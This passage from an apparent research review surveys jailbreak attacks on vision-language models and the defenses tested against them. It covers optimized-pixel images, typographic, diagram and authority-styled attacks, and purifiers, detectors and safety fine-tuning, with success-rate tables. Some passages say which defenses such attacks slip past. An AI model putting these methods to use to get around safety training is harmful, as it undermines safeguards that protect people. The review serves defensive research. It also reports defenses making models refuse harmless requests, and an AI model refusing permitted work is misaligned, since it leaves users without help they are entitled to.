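UltraBreak's result is consistent with the 2024 failures. Schaeffer and colleagues had tested images made by standard optimization on a family of research models, and they said they were not claiming that transfer was impossible. UltraBreak shows that those failures were due at least partly to how the images were made, and that developers can't rely on models being naturally immune to images made using other models.

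In October 2026, Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported in *Jailbreak Connectivity* that their attack worked on much newer commercial models, beating FigStep's ASR by 24.7 points on GPT-5.6 and 27.3 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack learns from the target models' responses to earlier attack images, so it isn't purely a transfer attack. Needing those responses does little to protect a company, because any customer can send images and read the responses.

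### Purification

Qi and colleagues tested a purifier called DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image and then uses an image-generating diffusion model to restore a clean picture. The noise step is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \eta$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $\eta$ is random noise and $\sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}$ sets how much noise to add. The hope is that the noise swamps the attack pattern while leaving enough of the picture for the diffusion model to rebuild. They tried noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on MiniGPT-4 and measured toxic outputs:

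| Attack image | No defense | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 16/255$ | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| $\varepsilon = 32/255$ | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| $\varepsilon = 64/255$ | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Medium noise brought every attack close to the 34.8% measured with a harmless image. The faintest attack largely survived both low and high noise, so a defender can't rely on turning the noise up. Qi and colleagues' conclusion that all three levels worked is therefore too generous. Purification also can't make the model any safer than it was before the attack.

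### Detecting a shift after denoising

CIDER uses denoising to detect attacks. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that many attack images still worked after denoising, but that they became less similar to harmful requests in the encoder's feature space, which makes them detectable. Attack images start out closer to such requests than clean photographs do, apparently because optimization has put some of the harmful meaning into the pixels, and denoising removes part of that meaning.

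CIDER compares the user's text with the image before and after denoising, and refuses the request if

$$\langle E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{img}(o)} \rangle - \langle E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{img}(d)} \rangle > \tau$$

Here $E_{\text{text}}$, $E_{\text{img}(o)}$ and $E_{\text{img}(d)}$ are the feature vectors of the text, the original image and the denoised image, and the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The change in similarity works better than the similarity itself, which varies too much between requests. Xu and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ so that 95% of clean images would pass.

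CIDER caught about 80% of 800 attacks that paired harmful requests with Qi and colleagues' images, and 94% of attacks made by Niu and colleagues' method. With CIDER, the attack success rate fell from 60% to zero on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. It added about a second per query. However, the 800 attacks combined 160 requests with what works out to only five images, so they were much less varied than 800 separate requests and images would be.

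CIDER also hurt performance on ordinary requests, lowering MM-Vet scores by about 30%. This is surprising for a filter designed to pass 95% of clean images. Xu and colleagues attributed the drop to CIDER's policy of refusing outright whenever it flags an image. The calibration may also have contributed, because they set the threshold using clean photographs paired with harmful requests. Everyday questions are usually about the picture, so removing detail from it could reduce its similarity to the question even when no one has tampered with the image.

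CIDER targets only optimized images. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) evaluates a detector on a wider range of attacks, including Qi and colleagues' and some that disguise a harmful request instead of optimizing pixels.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model itself. During training, developers repeatedly generate the most damaging perturbation they can find and teach the model to respond correctly anyway:

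$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x + \delta), y) \right]$$

The inner step finds the perturbation $\delta$, within an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, that most increases the model's error $\mathcal{L}$. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error. In 2023, Qi and colleagues considered this method to require too much computation for large language models. They also pointed out that it usually assumes small perturbations, while a jailbreak image doesn't have to look normal.

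Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, reduced the computation needed for adversarial training with a method called E2AT (earlier named ProEAT), which trains only the connector and the language model and leaves the image encoder unchanged. They paired 520 harmful questions with perturbed images, added optimized text and trained the models to refuse. They also included normal conversations to keep the models useful.

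The main tests used text attacks, FigStep and query-relevant images, so they provide little evidence about optimized images. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate fell from 36% to 18% for FigStep and from 32% to zero for query-relevant images. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 54.5% to 57.7%, but on another model, mPLUG-Owl2, it fell from 65.0% to 61.5%.

It is unclear how much of this protection came from the image perturbations. On Bunny, a small model, training without them still cut FigStep's ASR from 42% to 14%, so learning to refuse probably accounted for much of the protection. The ASR for query-relevant images fell only from 15% to 14%, but it dropped to zero when Lu and colleagues trained with perturbed images and without the optimized text. Training on perturbed images may therefore help against some pictures with readable meaning, which is more than one would expect from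 AdaShield's division between the two kinds of attack.

### Attackers who know the defense

Qi and colleagues were much more cautious about such defenses than Wang and colleagues were a year later in the AdaShield paper. They warned that DiffPure might fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker designs the image with the defense in mind. They had good reason to worry, because in a 2017 study they cited, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

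The DiffPure results don't show whether purification would stop an attacker who planned for it, because Qi and colleagues had optimized their images against an undefended model. CIDER's main test has the same limitation because it reused those images, and Xu and colleagues reported no test against an attacker who knew about the detector. A fair test would let the attacker optimize against the whole system, including the purifier or detector.

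Lu and colleagues ran what they called adaptive tests, which assumed an attacker who fully understood their defense. They made 100 attempts with each of three attacks on LLaVA. Adversarial training reduced the ASR of BAP from 68% to 2%, of GCG from 98% to 8% and of AutoDAN from 100% to 8%. GCG and AutoDAN optimize text. Only BAP alters the image, making changes that *Jailbreaks on Vision Language Model via Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes as small and imperceptible.

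The BAP result is encouraging, but Lu and colleagues gave few details about how the attacks exploited knowledge of the defense. They also trained the model on perturbations of at most 8/255, half the smallest limit that Qi and colleagues used. A real attacker doesn't have to respect any limit.

Purifiers and detectors protect a service that runs them on every image, but if a model's weights are public, an attacker can download the model and run it without them.

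## How do the two kinds compare, and does every attack fit one of them?

Researchers who ran both kinds of attack on the same models found neither clearly more effective. The ranking changed with the judge, and on older models a blank image did about as well as an optimized one. Several attacks combine the two kinds or fit neither definition well.

### Both kinds on the same models

Weng and colleagues built MMJ-Bench because researchers had tested their attacks on different requests and scored them in different ways. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and ran three attacks of each kind on six open models from the LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL families. The structure-based attacks were FigStep, MM-SafetyBench's query-relevant images, and HADES. The perturbation-based attacks were Qi and colleagues' method at three limits on pixel changes, Niu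 and colleagues' ImgJP, and AttackVLM. GPT-4 and HarmBench's classifier each judged the answers.

The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR). GPT-4's figure for typed requests leaves out LLaVA-1.5.

| Input | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request, no image | 29.2% | 22.6% |
| Typed request, blank image | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| FigStep | 51.7% | 25.1% |
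| MM-SafetyBench | 39.1% | 22.2% |
| HADES | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, $\varepsilon = 16/255$ | 41.5% | 36.5% |
| Qi and colleagues, $\varepsilon = 64/255$ | 39.5% | 36.6% |
| Qi and colleagues, no limit | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| ImgJP | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| AttackVLM | 42.3% | 38.1% |

HADES and FigStep were the strongest attacks when GPT-4 scored the answers, but every perturbation-based attack beat every structure-based one when the HarmBench classifier scored them. Weng and colleagues suggest that models often described the harmful content of a picture without doing what the request asked, and that GPT-4 counted these descriptions as harmful. They probably contributed to this by giving GPT-4 only the answer and asking whether anything in it was unsafe. The HarmBench classifier is the better judge if a jailbreak means getting a model to answer a forbidden request. Under its scoring,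 the structure-based attacks did little better than typing the request.

Some of the low ASRs again came from models misunderstanding the input. InstructBLIP often repeated the words in FigStep's picture, and MiniGPT-4 took the task as a request to draw something and apologized that it couldn't. FigStep's ASR on InstructBLIP was 54% when GPT-4 scored the answers and 14% when the classifier did, probably because repeated harmful words look unsafe to a judge given only the answer.

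### The blank image

The blank image is the natural control for the perturbation-based attacks, which also send the request as ordinary text. By the classifier's scores, it did as well as Qi and colleagues' strongest images. One reason is that Weng and colleagues were testing transfer, so they made those images on different models from the ones they attacked. They used MiniGPT-4 to make images for the other families, and InstructBLIP to make images for MiniGPT-4.

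But transfer can't be the whole explanation. The three models used to optimize ImgJP's image included both MiniGPT-4 models in the test, and the blank image still beat ImgJP's on both, by 60.5% to 51.0% on the smaller one and 73.5% to 60.0% on the larger. AttackVLM also used responses from the target models. Either the optimization was weak, or a blank image already removed most of the refusals that an optimized image could.

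InstructBLIP was the exception, with an ASR of 10.5% for a blank image and between 38.0% and 47.5% for Qi and colleagues' images. This fits their finding that images made on MiniGPT-4 transfer well to InstructBLIP. On the other five models, the ASR averaged 45.8% for the blank image and 38.7% for Qi and colleagues' unlimited attack.

The effect of a blank image also appears outside MMJ-Bench. *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HADES, reports that adding a blank image to a typed request raised ASR from 26.1% to 54.1% on LLaVA-1.5 and from zero to 23.3% on Gemini Pro Vision. On GPT-4V, ASR fell slightly, from 4.8% to 3.9%. The weakness seems to have faded since then, because blank images added almost nothing in MMJailBench's 2026 test of newer models.

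### Defenses in MMJ-Bench

Weng and colleagues also tested four defenses, but ran AdaShield only on structure-based attacks and CIDER only on perturbation-based ones. Each did very well against the attacks it was built for, but these tests don't show whether it would fail against the other kind.

Researchers have tested VLGuard and JailGuard against both kinds of attack. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduces VLGuard, a safety training set of 2,000 images and about 3,000 instructions with suitable answers. A model trained on it learns to explain what is wrong with a harmful image. Each harmless image comes with two instructions, and the model learns to answer the harmless one and refuse the harmful one.

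JailGuard (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) is a detector that makes several altered copies of an input, sends them all to the model and compares the responses. If the responses differ too much, it treats the input as an attack. Weng and colleagues made the copies by rotating the images at random, and had the model refuse whenever JailGuard detected an attack.

The next table gives the average ASR that remained, as scored by the HarmBench classifier. VLGuard's figures cover four of the six models.

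| Attack | No defense | AdaShield, adaptive | CIDER | JailGuard | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25.1% | 0.9% | – | 12.0% | 8.5% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 22.2% | 2.0% | – | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| HADES | 26.4% | 2.8% | – | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| Qi and colleagues, no limit | 39.8% | – | 2.8% | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| ImgJP | 42.1% | – | 2.7% | 20.8% | 2.3% |
| AttackVLM | 38.1% | – | – | 19.6% | 0.8% |

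VLGuard stopped every attack of both kinds on both LLaVA models. It helped Qwen-VL much less, reducing FigStep's ASR only from 42% to 33% and MM-SafetyBench's from 27% to 25%. JailGuard, the weakest of the four, detected 27% to 46% of attacks on LLaVA-1.5 but 63% to 87% on Qwen-VL, a difference that Weng and colleagues attribute to JailGuard's dependence on the model's own safety training.

VLGuard's success against optimized images is surprising, since its training set has none. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests whenever an image is present, which would help against both kinds. But most of the optimized images it succeeded against were transferred from other models. Zong and colleagues found that white-box attacks still made their fine-tuned models more harmful, though less harmful than the original models under the same attack.

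They also tested whether safety training on text alone was enough. On LLaVA-1.5, FigStep's ASR was 90.4% before safety training, 87.0% after training on text and zero after VLGuard. At least for this older model, learning to refuse typed requests did little to make it refuse the same kind of request shown in an image, as the FigStep paper had argued.

### What the defenses cost

Each defense also affected how well the models answered ordinary image questions. These are their scores on MM-Vet, out of 100:

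| Model | No defense | JailGuard | CIDER | VLGuard | AdaShield, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.6 | 28.5 | 19.1 | 30.7 | 15.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 30.5 | 29.8 | 26.2 | 33.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 49.2 | 24.6 | 29.2 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 26.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 | – | 29.9 |
| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 22.7 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, 13B | 19.7 | 4.9 | 16.1 | – | 24.7 |

AdaShield cut LLaVA-1.5's score on ordinary tasks from 30.6 to 15.2, a larger loss than CIDER caused on the same model. In the later DefenSee comparison, it also made a LLaVA model refuse many harmless requests. These results conflict with Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the two detectors, JailGuard and CIDER, harm ordinary performance while VLGuard and AdaShield barely affect it or improve it. The conclusion does hold for VLGuard.

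VLGuard preserves most of a model's helpfulness only when ordinary training examples are mixed with the safety data. Zong and colleagues measured this with questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a process on a computer. LLaVA-1.5 answered 91.2% of them before the training, 41.6% after training on the safety data alone, and 80.8% when 5,000 ordinary examples were added. The effect on helpfulness also varies by model. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that VLGuard made InternVL2-8B overly defensive and noticeably less helpful. LLaVA-1.5 stayed helpful in the same study, apparently because the ordinary examples came from its original training data.

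### A broader test in 2025

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and 15 defenses with requests from 50 categories of risk. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful, addresses the request and has enough detail. By this strict standard, FigStep's ASR on LLaVA-1.5 was 15.5%. MMJ-Bench reported 50.5% or 84.0%, depending on the judge, and Zong and colleagues, who searched for refusal phrases, reported 90.4%. The requests also differed, so the judge doesn't account for the whole gap.

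We can't tell from the benchmark which kind is stronger, because Jia and colleagues ran the white-box attacks only on a MiniGPT-4 model and the black-box attacks on ten newer models. On MiniGPT-4, ImgJP had an ASR of 15.4%, Qi and colleagues' attack 47.9%, and JPS, which optimizes the image and text in turn, 62.9%. On the newer models, FigStep's ASR ranged from 4.2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to 51.3% on GLM-4.1V, an open model.

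Unlike MMJ-Bench, OmniSafeBench-MM ran CIDER on attacks without optimized pixels. It also included Uniguard, which Jia and colleagues describe as a purification method. The table shows ASR on GPT-4o for FigStep and two newer attacks, CS-DJ and MML. CS-DJ distracts the model with a collage of images, and MML disguises the request with a transformation that the model has to undo.

| Defense | FigStep | CS-DJ | MML |
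|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 23.0% | 56.6% |
| AdaShield, fixed | 1.3% | 9.1% | 37.9% |
| Uniguard | 6.3% | 3.5% | 49.5% |
| CIDER | 9.2% | 3.2% | 55.5% |
| MLLM-Protector | 4.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% |

The FigStep results support AdaShield's original argument. A safety prompt stopped most of the attacks, purification stopped about a third, and CIDER stopped almost none. CS-DJ doesn't follow the same pattern. It uses no optimized noise, yet CIDER and Uniguard both did better against it than AdaShield. CIDER may be reacting to unusual-looking images in general, although this test can't confirm that.

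MML fits neither definition well. A person can't read the harmful meaning in its image without undoing the transformation, and nobody has optimized the pixels. Input defenses built for either kind did little against it. MLLM-Protector, which checks the model's answer instead of its input, stopped nearly all MML attacks, but another answer checker, ShieldLM, left MML's ASR at 56.3%. The comparison doesn't include false refusal rates, so a defense that stops most attacks might also be blocking harmless requests.

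### Newer commercial models

*Dressed in Authority* compares one attack of each kind on four commercial models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen-VL-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qi and colleagues' perturbation-based attack had an average ASR between 1.2% and 4.0%, compared with 16.1% to 32.2% for query-relevant images, the structure-based attack. On GPT-4o, the unmodified harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time when paired with ordinary photographs, so the optimized images may have made the model more likely to refuse. The comparison puts perturbation-based attacks at a disadvantage because it relies on the transfer of images made with a 2023 method, and UltraBreak would be a fairer test.

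Structure-based attacks have weakened too, though not on every model. On GPT-5.1, query-relevant images raised ASR only from 5.4% to 7.6%. *StructBreak* reports that typographic attacks work much less well on models such as GPT-5, and attributes this to better text recognition and targeted defenses. In its test, FigStep's ASR on GPT-5 was 38%, compared with 33% for typing the original request. On Qwen2.5-VL, FigStep raised ASR from 19% to 92%.

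### Attacks that combine the two kinds

HADES moves the key phrase of a request into a typographic image, adds a generated picture of the subject, and places an optimized image above them. Li and colleagues measured what each step contributed on 750 harmful instructions:

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA with Llama 2 | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full request typed, key phrase also pictured | 65.6% | 31.1% | 34.4% | 1.7% |
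| Key phrase only in the picture | 58.1% | 37.6% | 51.3% | 3.2% |
| Generated picture added | 78.5% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 15.1% |
| Optimized image added | 90.3% | 82.5% | – | – |

Removing the key phrase from the typed text lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaVA-1.5, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the model's poor reading of words in images. Adding the optimized image raised ASR by about 12 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 and 18 on the LLaVA model built on Llama 2, even though the readable content already worked well. They couldn't optimize an image for Gemini or GPT-4V because they had no access to the weights.

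MMJ-Bench used the full version of HADES, so its strongest "structure-based" attack, as scored by GPT-4, was a hybrid of the two kinds. AdaShield's adaptive version still cut HADES's attack success rate from 26.4% to 2.8%. This is the closest that either benchmark came to testing AdaShield on optimized pixels.

Jailbreak in Pieces is harder to place because the same pixels do both jobs. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2024), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, choose a harmful target, such as a picture of a forbidden object, and look for a harmless-looking image that the encoder turns into nearly the same features:

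$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \left\lVert H_{\text{harm}} - E_{\text{img}}(x) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $H_{\text{harm}}$ is the target's feature vector, $E_{\text{img}}$ is the image encoder and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of allowed images. The language model receives the image only as encoder features, so it responds much as if it had received the target. The accompanying text is a general request that mentions nothing harmful.

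Shayegani and colleagues tested four kinds of target on LLaVA, and three people judged the answers. Images that imitated a picture of harmful words had an attack success rate of 84.9%, the same as images that imitated a picture of a harmful object. Imitating both together raised the rate to 87.0%. Images that imitated the features of typed words succeeded only 0.7% of the time. CLIP keeps images and text in separate regions of its feature space, and Shayegani and colleagues suspect that an image optimized toward the text region doesn't resemble anything the model has learned to interpret.

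This attack is perturbation-based in how the image is made, but its effect on the model is closer to FigStep's, because harmful meaning arrives through the image while the text stays harmless. The difference matters when choosing a defense, because software that reads words in images would find nothing, but purification could disrupt the pattern. A safety prompt might also work, since the model perceives the harmful subject that a person can't see.

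### Diagrams and signs of authority

Two attacks from 2026 depend on how the image presents a request. *StructBreak* spreads the meaning of a harmful request across a complicated diagram and prompts the model to analyze the diagram. *Dressed in Authority* puts a harmful request on a page that looks like it came from a trusted institution.

Both attacks can count as structure-based in the broad sense, but that label leaves out what the researchers think makes them effective: the diagram's complexity in one case and the page's official appearance in the other. Neither feature is harmful in itself, so a filter for harmful images has little to detect. In *Dressed in Authority*, GPT-4.1 gave most of the attack images its lowest toxicity rating, and blocking the images with the highest rating barely reduced the number of successful attacks.

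StructBreak had an average ASR of 92% on six models, including 95% on GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is inflated because StructBreak's tool kept only diagrams that had already worked on a test model, and GPT-5 was one of the three test models. The rates on Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were not test models, were 82% and 97%. The authority attack reached 61.2% on GPT-5.1, 63.6% on Gemini 3 and 60.2% on Grok 4.1.

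Much of the effect again comes from wording. In StructBreak's test, rewording the typed request without any diagram raised the average ASR from 27.7% to 51.7%, more than a third of the total gain. On GPT-4o, rewriting the request as a neutral headline raised the authority attack's ASR from about 9% to 35%, and adding the official-looking page raised it to 66%. The page's large effect agrees with MMJailBench's finding that authorization documents raised ASR more than images of danger did.

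AdaShield did much worse against the authority attack than against FigStep. The authority attack still had an ASR between 35% and 54% across five categories of harm with AdaShield, and between 34% and 59% with Llama Guard 4, a separate model that checks both image and text.
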